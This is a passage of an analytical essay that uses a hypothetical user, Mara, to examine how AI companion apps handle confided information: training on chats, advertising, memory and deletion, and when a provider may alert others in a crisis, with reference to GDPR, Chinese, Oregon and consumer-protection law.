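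The clause on other people is even stranger. Users must not share anyone else's personal data. If they do, they alone must make sure that the person receives notice of Replika's privacy policy, and they must tell Luka immediately. Mara would have to tell her sister that a chatbot company now knows about the pregnancy, though presumably almost no users give such notice.

Mozilla's page records that Luka once promised that humans could not see users' conversations. Luka's current policy provides for human review "where necessary" to detect a risk of serious harm. This change may well be an improvement, given what Mara wrote, but users who signed up under the old promise might reasonably want to know about it.

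### Training on Mara's drinking

Luka collects "small portions" of messages, anonymises them immediately, and uses them to train its safety software and improve the chatbot. It relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The outside companies whose models write some of the replies are not allowed to train on the chats. But in its policy's section on sensitive data, Luka promises to process such information "solely to generate conversational responses and deliver core app functionality". That seems to mean Mara's sentence about her drinking should never enter the training sample. Luka would need either to filter out sensitive messages before sampling, or to argue that the sentence stops being Mara's health information once her name is gone. The policy describes no such filter, and if Luka made the argument, it would still have to explain what entitles it to process the sentence before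 removing her name.

Character.AI trains on chats by default, and only users in the European Economic Area and the UK can opt out, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, a third-party guide to such terms. Opting out covers only what they write afterwards. Mara could opt out in Dublin but not in Sacramento, and even in Dublin she would need to find the setting before the evening she mentioned the drinking to keep that chat out of training. Offering an opt-out is not the same as getting explicit consent, so Character.AI would need something more to satisfy Article 9 for health data.

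A friend who has sat up with one drinker is usually better at sitting up with the next, and nobody thinks the friend has stolen anything. Training on an anonymous snippet is similar, except that the company copies the words, chooses them for its own reasons, and sells what it learns. Most of the objection would disappear if the company asked permission first.

### Advertisements and upgrades

Replika does well on advertising. In its policy, Luka promises never to use the content of conversations for marketing or advertising, or to let advertising partners see it. But Replika's *Cookie Policy* lists Meta, Google and the measurement firm AppsFlyer as recipients of information about sign-ups, page visits and purchases. In Europe, Luka shares this information only if the user agrees, while in the United States it does so until the user objects. Meta may therefore learn that Mara pays for a companion,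 but not what she tells the companion.

Other companies promise less. ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Privacy Policy*, a summary of the August 2025 version, lists chats among the information that the company may use to tailor advertising and infer what users like. Character.AI has since revised the policy. The broad wording allows the company to choose advertisements by what people confide, but doesn't prove that it does so. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's policy has covered conversations with Meta AI since December 2025. When Meta announced the change, it said that it would not use conversations about health to choose advertisements. That should protect Mara if Meta's software recognises that she is writing about her health, but it might not recognise this if she writes only that she had finished the second bottle before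 the news came on. Facebook also records what people tell the AI about other users, so it could hold information about Mara's sister even if her sister has never spoken to the AI.

Under the GDPR, a company would need Mara's explicit consent to choose advertisements for her based on her drinking. A friend might well mention a clinic, and she might be grateful. But she would want to know if the clinic was paying the friend for each introduction, and she would be appalled if a wine merchant was paying for introductions instead.

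An offer of a paid upgrade is harder to catch because no other business is involved. Suppose the companion offers Mara a premium plan, with longer and more affectionate conversations, on the night she says she is drinking again, like the loan on the low evening. Luka's promise about marketing should rule this out, since an upgrade offer is surely marketing, but the promise covers only the content of conversations. Luka also analyses sign-ups, subscriptions and the features people use, and links these records to each account. With such records, a company could discover that people who open the app at three every morning for two weeks are more likely to subscribe, and make its offer then, without reading any conversations. Nothing suggests that Luka does this. But a friend whom Mara phoned at three every night would realise she was in a bad way, whatever she talked about, so a rule against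 exploiting her would have to cover the timing of her conversations as well as their content.

### Who pays for the companion

The companies have a reasonable case for advertising. Every reply uses computing power that they have to pay for, and many users pay nothing. Advertising can keep a companion free for someone who could not afford a subscription, let alone a therapist. OpenAI, for instance, tested advertisements on its free tier and on Go.

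Companies have a stronger case for training. Luka told the Italian authority that it used its snippets partly to develop filters against inappropriate replies. A model that responds well when Mara writes that she does not want to live has probably learned from messages like hers. If companies could train only on volunteers' chats, they might get plenty of cheerful conversations but few from people in crisis, and the model would be worst at answering messages like Mara's, where a good reply matters most.

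The argument about cost shows that somebody has to pay, but not that the money should come from Mara's secrets. Replika sells subscriptions and doesn't base advertising on chats. A company can also show everyone the same advertisement. The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of the argument in 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. It held that although Facebook is free, its users cannot reasonably expect the company to use their data to personalise advertising without their consent. But it accepted that if users refuse, a company might offer them an equivalent service for an appropriate fee. Mara might then have to pay for discretion that a friend would give her for nothing, and users who couldn't pay would have less of it.

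Companies use the argument about training to justify more than it supports. It supports learning from crisis messages to handle crises better, but offers little support for training that makes the companion more charming or the upgrade offer more tempting. It also doesn't explain why companies shouldn't ask users' permission. People often agree to let a friend repeat their story, without their name, to someone in the same trouble. Some users would refuse, and companies could partly make up for the missing conversations by paying people to write realistic ones, though these would probably be worse.

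It is hard to choose when to ask for consent. At sign-up, Mara doesn't yet know what she will say, and a consent box on the night she admits to drinking would be tactless at best. A provider could ask some weeks later, show her the passages it wants to use, and let her remove some.

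## Keeping to agreed terms: remembering, raising and forgetting

If the companion asks Mara next week whether she has had a drink, the provider breaks the only term she set, even if it hides her drinking from every outsider and never uses it for training or advertising. Two of the five duties cover this. A confidant should reveal and raise only what the owner agreed to, and should settle the terms with the owner and revise them when she asks.

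### Keeping, using and mentioning

A friend who knows about the drinking might suggest a walk instead of the pub and give no reason. She has kept the information and used it without mentioning it. Mara's request forbids only mentioning it. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) separates the same three permissions for AI companions: to retain information, to use it in a particular context, and to make that use explicit.

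Users seldom give the first permission explicitly. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of its participants' memory entries without any detectable instruction from them. A friend also remembers without permission, because she can't help it. But Mara can hardly agree to what a company keeps unless she can see it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) told five AI products 83 personal facts about invented users, then checked how many they could find. ChatGPT's memory page listed 40% of the facts, but they found 71% by asking it about one fact at a time. For Replika, the figures were 39% and 48%.

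The second permission is harder to check because Mara can't see the suggestions a companion leaves out. Guo and colleagues insist that using information without mentioning it still counts as use, and that a ban on raising a subject doesn't permit a system to exploit it covertly.

### What users want from a companion's memory

Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, many of them on Chinese apps such as Xingye and Doubao. Six exploratory interviews led them to focus on memory, and they identified eight themes in the other eight.

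Participants felt cared for when a companion remembered things, and let down when it ignored what they had told it. They wanted it to work memories naturally into the conversation rather than announce that it remembered. One liked being asked, "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" The companion's use of memory also had to suit the moment. The same participant was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because they had been in a low mood two days earlier.

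The fourth theme is closest to Mara's request. Participants didn't want the companion to reopen subjects they had closed. One described a companion that kept returning to a painful experience despite several attempts to move on. The fifth theme is control, and participants wanted different amounts of it. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it stored.

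Participants also wanted old information to lapse. One companion was still treating a cold as current weeks later, and one participant thought a companion should remember a passing mood for no more than a week. Participants disliked companions turning a few remarks into a fixed label, such as "introverted". Finally, they wanted memories to be true, about the right person and in proportion. One companion made so much of a character's green agate watch that the detail lost its charm.

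Eight people can show that these complaints exist, but not how common they are.

### Mara and the party

Guo and colleagues turned the themes into Reconsider, a set of instructions that a provider can add to the text it gives the model. The instructions tell the model to treat the user's history as optional material and to use as little of it as a good reply requires. The model puts each item through five checks in order, and a strong result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. It then ignores the item, lets it shape the reply silently, mentions it within limits, or asks first, with a question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal the item's content.

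Suppose three weeks after her request, Mara says she is going to a colleague's party on Saturday and asks what to bring. The memory software finds the note about her drinking and adds it to the text the model reads.

| Check | Question | The note about Mara's drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is it, and is it still true? | It is Mara's own, but weeks old. She may have stopped. |
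| Boundary and permission | Does the user allow this use now? | She forbade any mention. That rules out hints too, such as "look after yourself on Saturday". |
| Marginal value | Would the reply be worse without it? | Yes, if the companion would otherwise suggest a bottle of wine. |
| Present justification | Why now? | She is choosing a gift, which may justify quiet use. Nothing she wrote invites talk about drinking. |
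| Scope | How much does it support? | It supports leaving wine off the list. It doesn't support telling her to stay at home. |

The second check rules out mentioning the note, regardless of the other checks. It also rules out asking first, since "May I bring up something you told me about alcohol?" already brings it up. The companion can still ignore the note or use it silently. Reconsider requires the model to drop anything the user has barred, but Mara barred only the mention, and a companion that ignored the note might recommend prosecco when a tactful friend would suggest flowers. Silent use seems closer to what Mara wanted, provided it stays this narrow. If the companion instead talked her out of going, it would be influencing a decision for a reason that she never heard and couldn't dispute.

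Mara might instead write that she is afraid she'll drink on Saturday. Because she has raised the subject herself, a companion that pretended to know nothing about it would seem cold. Under the first check, what a user says now overrides an older record, but only on the points it covers. Mara has allowed the subject in this conversation, but perhaps not a follow-up on Sunday morning. A friend would probably ask whether Mara wanted her to check how it went. People revise their terms by asking such questions, and a companion could do the same as long as the software saved the answer.

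### How well the procedure works

To test Reconsider, Guo and colleagues wrote 80 short scenarios based on the eight interviews and gave them to five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Each model answered every scenario twice, once with Reconsider and once with a few brief rules. Two AI judges compared the 400 pairs of replies blind. GPT-6 Pro chose the Reconsider reply in 36.5% of pairs and the brief-rules reply in 21.3%, a margin of 15 points. Fable 5.1 chose the Reconsider reply in 50.8% and the brief-rules reply in 28.0%, a margin of 23 points. The remaining pairs were ties.

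One scenario shows the kind of improvement the judges liked. A user had worried about an exam for two weeks, but had now finished it, felt good and wanted to celebrate. With the brief rules, DeepSeek's model suggested putting aside "the sleeplessness" and the fear of failing, which brought both up again. With Reconsider, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal or a film.

The procedure can also make a companion too reticent. Another user was sleeping badly over "that thing", and the history contained two likely candidates, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With Reconsider, xAI's Grok named neither and asked the user to explain. Both judges preferred the reply that offered both possibilities.

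These results are weak evidence about what people want, because no person rated the replies. When both judges picked a reply, they picked the same one only 68% of the time, and each gave relatively generous scores to models from its own company. The gains were clear for DeepSeek and Gemini, depended on the judge for Grok, and were inconclusive for GPT and Claude. One team also wrote both the procedure and the test scenarios, drawing on the same few interviews.

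Guo and colleagues also tested a version of the instructions that kept the general advice on conversation but removed everything specific to memory. On DeepSeek's model, the full procedure beat this version by only 10 and 9 points, compared with 41 and 35 against the brief rules. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the general advice rather than the five checks.

Reconsider wouldn't be a safeguard even with a perfect score, because the note about the drinking stays in the model's input beside an instruction not to mention it, and the model may mention it anyway. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that actually excluding the note would require a separate step to remove it before the model writes anything. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) similarly recommends checking the user's permission before the software retrieves a memory.

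But removing the note is a crude way to keep Mara's terms, because a model that never sees it might suggest prosecco. An instruction such as "never mention Mara's drinking" would disclose her drinking to the model. A provider could instead give the model only a preference ("suggest gifts without alcohol") and have a second program check each reply for references to drinking before Mara sees it. That program would block some harmless sentences, and it would have to allow the subject when Mara raised it herself.

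### What deleting removes

Mara may decide that she would rather the companion didn't know something. She can ask it in conversation to forget, but *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) reports that asking ChatGPT to forget something does not remove it.

If Mara deletes her message from the visible chat, she also has to delete the companion's reply, which probably said something like "I'm sorry you're drinking again". *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) uses a milder example, in which a user wants an assistant to forget the purchase of a fourth bicycle. The researchers also had to delete the assistant's congratulations, which repeated the number. Other messages can also reveal a deleted fact. In one conversation in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a reader could still work out where the user was after the messages stating it had been deleted. Mara's complaints about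 hangovers would reveal her drinking in the same way.

Users usually have to clear the memory store separately. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that ChatGPT users must delete saved memories, chats, files and data from connected apps separately. Jarin and colleagues tested what remains after a user does everything the settings allow. They deleted the chats and memories, waited 48 hours and then asked about the facts they had deleted. All five products still revealed some of them. Averaged over the tests, Claude revealed the fact in 2% of its answers, Replika in 15% and ChatGPT in 18%. In one version of the test, Replika revealed the invented users' alcohol use about 92% of the time.

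That last figure should worry Mara, but it calls for some caution. The study used only two invented users, and a model can guess how often someone drinks more easily than it can guess a passport number. Jarin and colleagues also describe how they deleted data from the four general assistants but don't describe how they deleted it from Replika, so it is hard to judge how thorough the Replika deletion was.

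Deleting data from backups is a problem for companies of every kind. In 2025, 32 European data-protection authorities questioned 764 organisations about deletion, and the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists backups among seven recurring difficulties. It also suggests further guidance on what deleting data from them "without undue delay" means. A backup threatens Mara's terms less than the memory store does, because the companion doesn't use it when writing replies. But if an engineer restores an old copy after a fault, the note about the drinking could come back with it. The company therefore needs to keep a list of deletions and repeat them after every restoration.

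If the company has trained a model on Mara's messages, deleting them from the model may be impracticable. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK's data-protection regulator accepts that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model". The company can still remove her messages from the next model's training data. European regulators decided in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so whether Mara's rights apply to the current model depends on whether anyone could extract her data from it.

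### Rights to copy and erase

Article 15 of the GDPR lets Mara ask the company whether it holds data about her and get a copy. The copy should include the notes the memory software wrote as well as the messages she typed, because both are about her. The company normally has a month to answer. Article 20 also lets her get a machine-readable copy of the data she provided and take it to another service, though that copy probably leaves out whatever the software inferred.

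Under Article 17, Mara can have her data erased only if one of six grounds applies. The most useful to her is that she has withdrawn her explicit consent to the processing of her health data. The company can refuse for any of five reasons, for example if it needs the data for a legal claim.

Mara, though, wanted a companion that knew about her drinking but didn't mention it. Article 16 would let her correct the note once she had stopped drinking, and Article 18 would let her restrict the company to little more than storing it, but only in a few situations, such as a dispute over accuracy. Consent might get her closer if the company had asked separately for permission to keep the note, use it and mention it, because she could then withdraw only the last. The GDPR requires consent for specific purposes, but a company would probably describe all three as one purpose, conversation.

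According to Latham & Watkins, Article 16 of China's Interim Measures requires providers to give users options to copy, delete and otherwise manage their interaction data, including chat history. Mara could use these options in the product itself, without needing a legal ground or writing to anyone. It is less clear whether the software's own notes count as interaction data. Providers must also keep whatever network logs the law requires, so some trace of her conversations may survive.

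China's Personal Information Protection Law adds that when data is technically hard to delete, the company must stop doing anything with it except storing and protecting it. Both legal systems can thus separate keeping information from using it, but neither clearly makes Mara's distinction between using it and mentioning it.

### When the company forgets

Many users complain instead that their companions forget. Some of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed feared losing their companion's memory more than they feared surveillance. A Replika update in December 2020 did wipe companions' history with their users, and *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes the response on Reddit as grief rather than inconvenience.

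*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company ended or changed a companion that people were using. In 20 of them the company gave no adequate notice, and in 22 it gave users no practical help with the change. The companion app Chai tested showing only the last 14 days of chat, and users objected that they returned to older conversations to continue them. Soulmate gave users about a week's notice before it closed, but no way to save anything. Inflection handled its shift towards business customers better, giving users of its chatbot Pi a tool to export their conversations.

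Do and colleagues also measured distress in about seven million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 of these events. When a change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%, although the uncertainty range for the second figure includes the possibility of no change. Where the company had offered no help, the odds of expressing loneliness rose by roughly a further 49%. These figures come from software that classified public posts, not from diagnoses. Events mostly had to have drawn complaints to be listed, so the figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary update. Still, helping users through a change costs companies little, and these results give them a reason to do it.

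Letting users export their chats may not be enough. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) summarises a study by Banks of Soulmate's closure, in which some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service while others mourned a death. An export helps the first group much more than the second. It also creates another record to protect. If Mara exported her chats, the news of her sister's pregnancy would be in a file on her laptop.

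The law does little about such losses. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) finds that companies face few expectations or requirements to plan for continuity when they discontinue a companion. China's Measures require notice before a service closes, or a prompt announcement if advance notice is impossible. Under the GDPR, accidental loss of personal data counts as a breach, like a leak, so a company whose faulty update destroyed Mara's history might have to report the loss. That rule would not cover a company that deleted the history on purpose, and her right to a copy helps only if she requests one before the history is gone.

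### May a confidant forget?

People rarely think worse of a friend for forgetting a secret, but Mara would mind if her friend remembered the drinking and forgot the promise not to mention it. Software can easily do this. After a few weeks, the recent chat that the program gives the model may no longer include her request, while the note about her drinking still appears. A provider that wants to honour her terms has to keep the request for at least as long as the note.

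A company, like a friend, doesn't owe Mara a perfect memory. But if it advertises its companion's memory to sell the product, and she has spent months building that memory up, it should at least warn her before deleting it and let her take a copy.

Perfect recall changes the duty in another way. A friend's memory fades on its own, and Petronio's theory has no rule about how long a confidant may remember, perhaps because people have seldom needed one. The company's log doesn't fade, so Mara has to delete what a friend would have forgotten over time. *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that existing controls leave users to repair a system's memory one entry at a time, and that users often misunderstand what deletion achieves.

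The company could take over some of that work by letting its permission expire. The companion might stop using notes about moods and health after a month or two unless Mara renewed them, though she could still read the old conversations. That period would be too short for some users and too long for others, so she would need to be able to change it. She might also want to mark the drinking as over, which *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* suggests users should be able to do with any past event. The companion could then keep a record of the drinking but stop treating it as current.

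## When a confidence may be broken

If the duty not to pass information on had no exceptions, the company could not tell anyone that Mara's last message said she does not want to live, even if her next message described a plan. A close friend would probably stay on the phone and ask whether Mara's sister could come over. If Mara refused and seemed about to act, many friends would call the sister anyway. Few people would call that a betrayal, just as few would blame a child for revealing abuse that the family had kept secret.

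The company needs a reason to break a confidence only when it wants to tell another person what the user said. The companion can give the user a crisis line's number without such a reason, because nobody else learns anything from the reply.

### Referral, emergency contact and duty to protect

American companion laws mainly regulate how the companion responds to the user. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a companion to give anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts the contact details of the national 988 crisis line. If the user continues to express them, the companion must provide "additional intervention", which the company must design using clinical best practices. Tobey and colleagues find that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, escalation means more help from the companion itself,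 and the law never requires the company to tell a third person.

Oregon requires companies to publish their protocols and an annual count of the referrals they made. The public can learn how often companions referred users to a crisis line, but not whether anyone called it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* requires companies to report on their protocols to the attorney general.

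China's Interim Measures go further. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 12 requires providers to collect a guardian or emergency contact when a user signs up, and Article 13 sets two levels of response. If a user shows extreme mood swings, the companion must generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in an extreme state that threatens life or health, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide, the provider must step in and promptly tell the contact. It must do the same for a user suffering a major financial loss. The Measures require providers to protect users' privacy throughout, but don't specify what the contact may learn.

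The therapist's duty to protect a patient's intended victim comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman whom he did not name but who was easy to identify. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect an intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

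| Model | Who learns | What they learn | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State companion laws | Nobody outside the company | Nothing | Software, following the company's protocol | What the user types |
| China's Measures | A guardian or emergency contact | Not specified | The provider | Clear signs of a threat to life or of major financial loss |
| *Tarasoff* | The intended victim, the police or others who can help | Enough to protect the victim | The therapist, whose decision a court may later review | Professional judgement of a patient the therapist has met |

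A therapist can ask Mara another question, watch her face as she answers and arrange to see her on Thursday, while a company that runs an AI companion mostly has text from a very large number of people.

### Trusted contacts and police reports

ChatGPT is an assistant, but users confide many of the same things in it as in AI companions, and OpenAI has published detailed rules on when it shares what they say. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to crisis lines, while human reviewers see the chats of users planning to hurt others. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

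Since May 2026, adults have been able to name someone for ChatGPT to alert if they may be at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the user picks one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message, without details or a transcript, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and suggesting that they check in. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

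OpenAI doesn't require users to opt in before it reports a danger to other people. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to notifying the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk". OpenAI loosened its criteria after it failed to report Jesse Van Rootselaar. Its software flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and staff banned the account but didn't tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police attribute eight killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, to Van Rootselaar.

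O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would report the same account today. Reviewers no longer need to find a target, means and time in the chat. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

Anthropic also reports users to the police. Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, describes a user whom the company reported to San Francisco police in August over alleged threats against its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user, who had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle, told a newspaper that he was joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent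 ideas. She had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned acquiring a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

The authorities can also start the process by asking for a user's data. OpenAI responds to court orders and other legal demands, but it may also give them data if it believes in good faith that a person is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Read literally, this wording could include the user, so a police officer worried about Mara might get her data without a warrant.

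### The argument for telling someone

The argument for disclosure depends on three premises:

1. Some users who write such things are in real danger.
2. The company can recognise them.
3. Telling someone makes them safer.

The danger is the easiest to establish. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent in a given week. If that share has not changed, it would now be about 1.5 million people, since ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. But NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but thought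 she was worried about finding a job.

Recognising the people in danger is much harder, partly because they are so few. By OpenAI's figure, 1,500 in every million users express suicidal intent in a given week. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a program catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,425 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about seven in eight alerts would be false. A false alert does little harm if the program only shows a phone number, but a great deal if it calls the user's mother. A company therefore needs stronger evidence before it alerts someone else than before it changes the program's reply.

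Context matters even more for threats against others. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. He gave the example of a novelist working out a murder plot. The distinction is harder to make with companions because many users are acting out a story with the character.

Real systems also fail to detect some people at risk. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* tested the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents who have linked their account to their child's. Testers opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. In weeks of separate testing on older accounts, four alerts arrived, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three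 days after.

Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that the alerts failed. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts were newer than that, though others were not. The results are also for alerts to parents, and alerts to an adult's trusted contact might work better. In Common Sense Media's earlier tests, some mental-health apps for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes, so faster contact is possible.

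### The cost of looking

Companies would have to scan every user's messages to find ones like Mara's. The civil-liberties lawyer Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build such a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far", though she took seriously the worry that chatbots make mass killings easier to plan.

How much privacy users lose depends on what happens after the scan. A program can detect a suicidal sentence and add a crisis line's number to the reply without any employee seeing it, which seems to be all Oregon's law requires. Contacting Mara's sister is different, because false alarms are so common that a person should read the messages first. OpenAI has its reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. Reading more will help them avoid frightening families needlessly, but they will also see more of strangers' secrets.

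The people who review chats may not be able to read enough of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

Detection can also create new records. OpenAI has tested short safety summaries, which give the model context about a user's risk. In its own tests, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, which is a good reason to use them. But the summaries scored only 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A company that wrote one about Mara would hold another note about the worst night of her year, possibly with a mistake in it.

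### Whether telling someone helps

OpenAI bases its trusted contacts on expert guidance that social connection protects people from suicide. That guidance is a good reason to encourage friendships, but it doesn't show that a text message from a company has the same effect. OpenAI's announcement gives no results on whether contacts respond or users are safer afterwards.

The person contacted may also be the one endangering the user. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. If a woman named her husband as her contact when she signed up years ago and he is violent, China's Measures would have the provider contact him. Sending the police to someone who is suicidal can help, but it can also frighten them and make a bad night worse.

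Another risk is that people will stop confiding. Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that users were furious when OpenAI revealed it might report them to the police, but their anger doesn't show that they held anything back. The best evidence is indirect and comes from therapy. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims *raised* homicides by about 5%. Dangerous patients may have stopped talking, or therapists may have avoided treating them. This is only one study, and it didn't examine suicide, but it is a reason not to assume that a duty to warn must save lives.

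The objection is probably weaker for companions than for therapists, because a patient who stops confiding in a therapist loses treatment, and the value of confiding in a companion is much less certain. But Rottenberg told no one else. If she had expected the chatbot to tell her parents, she might have told them herself, or she might have told nobody, not even the chatbot, and then no one could have referred her for help.

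The argument justifies a reply that offers help, because a false alarm does so little harm. It is a much weaker argument for telling a third person. Before a company does that, it should have strong evidence of danger, a human review of the case, and some reason to think the person it tells will help.

### Mara's last message

Under Oregon's law, which takes effect in 2027, the companion would have to give Mara the contact details for the 988 crisis line. If she kept writing that she wanted to die, it would have to do more, but the company would not contact her sister.

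Under China's Measures, the answer depends on how one reads the threshold. Mara has written that she does not want to live, which falls short of City-Yuwa's example of carrying out a suicide. Latham & Watkins summarise the same clause as covering suicidal intent, which her message might show. A cautious provider would contact someone straight away, because staying silent would risk a fine if she came to harm, and the Measures set no specific penalty for alerting a contact too soon.

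*Tarasoff* would not require Mara's therapist to warn anyone, since Mara threatens no one else. In 1978 a California appeal court declined to extend the duty to a patient at risk of suicide. The therapist would still owe Mara reasonable care and would be expected to find out how serious the danger was.

That seems the right place for the companion to start too. It can ask Mara plainly whether she is thinking of killing herself and whether she has a plan, give her the number, and ask who she would like to have with her. If she names her sister, it can help her write the message, and she still decides who knows. If she refuses but describes a plan for tonight, the case for telling someone without her agreement becomes much stronger.

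The contact still needs very little information. Alcohol can raise the risk of suicide, so a reviewer has good reason to consider Mara's drinking, but her sister only needs to know that Mara may be in danger and that she should ring now. If her sister received a transcript, she would also learn about the drinking, and she might learn that Mara had told a chatbot about the pregnancy, which would be a bad thing to find out just before ringing.

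### Agreeing to the exceptions in advance

Therapists usually explain at the first session what they can't keep secret. If Mara's companion did the same and she went on confiding, its call to her sister would arguably be within the terms they had agreed on. In Petronio's theory, the companion would be following a linkage rule, which determines who else may know.

This works only if Mara knows about the rule. Al-Sibai found OpenAI's policy on police reports "buried in the middle of a lengthy blog post", where few people would read it or negotiate its terms. Oregon's requirement to publish the protocol on a website has the same weakness. The companion should instead state the rule in the first conversation and remind her when the subject comes up. The character must also not contradict the rule by promising that everything stays between them.

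Mara also needs some choice about the contact. In China she has to name one to use the service, while OpenAI lets her decide whether to have one, whom to pick and when to remove them. Of the arrangements here, a trusted contact is the closest to terms that two friends might agree on. But Mara can remove her sister on the night she needs her help. Some users might want to prevent this by choosing in advance to delay any removal by a day.

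In Dublin, consent also matters legally. The GDPR allows a company to use health data without consent to protect someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a woman typing messages probably isn't. Explicit consent given on a calmer day would give the company a stronger legal basis.

Advance notice matters less when the threat is to someone else. If Mara planned to hurt her boss, the case for warning him would depend on the danger to him, whether or not she had read the rules. Telling her beforehand would be fairer to her, but he would still have a claim to protection if she refused. Notice is also least informative in these cases. OpenAI made its criteria flexible to catch people who never mention a target or a date, so users can't know exactly what would lead to a report.

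Even a disclosure that Mara agreed to may upset her when it happens. OpenAI warns users that it may notify their contact. A company should also tell Mara afterwards whom it told and exactly what it said, because she will have to talk to her sister about it.

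## Presenting software as a friend: what consumer law requires

A company can explain in the first conversation when it will break a confidence, but the explanation does little good if the character later tells Mara, "your secret is safe with me". That sentence may also break consumer law if the company's privacy policy lets it train on her chats or show them to staff. The United States and the EU both prohibit businesses from misleading customers, and regulators in both can act without proving that the business intended to mislead them.

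### Two tests for a misleading promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices without defining them. The FTC (2016) still uses the definition from its 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is "material", meaning it would probably affect what the consumer does or decides about the product. If a practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers what a reasonable member of that group would think.

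Article 6 of the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a practice as misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every fact in it is correct. The practice must also be likely to cause the consumer to make a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have made. Article 7 also treats leaving out important information as misleading.

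The directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed and careful, which may not describe someone using an AI companion late at night. The directive allows for groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, but doesn't mention loneliness. BEUC, the umbrella body for Europe's consumer organisations, cites 2021 European Commission guidance under which vulnerability can depend on a person's situation.

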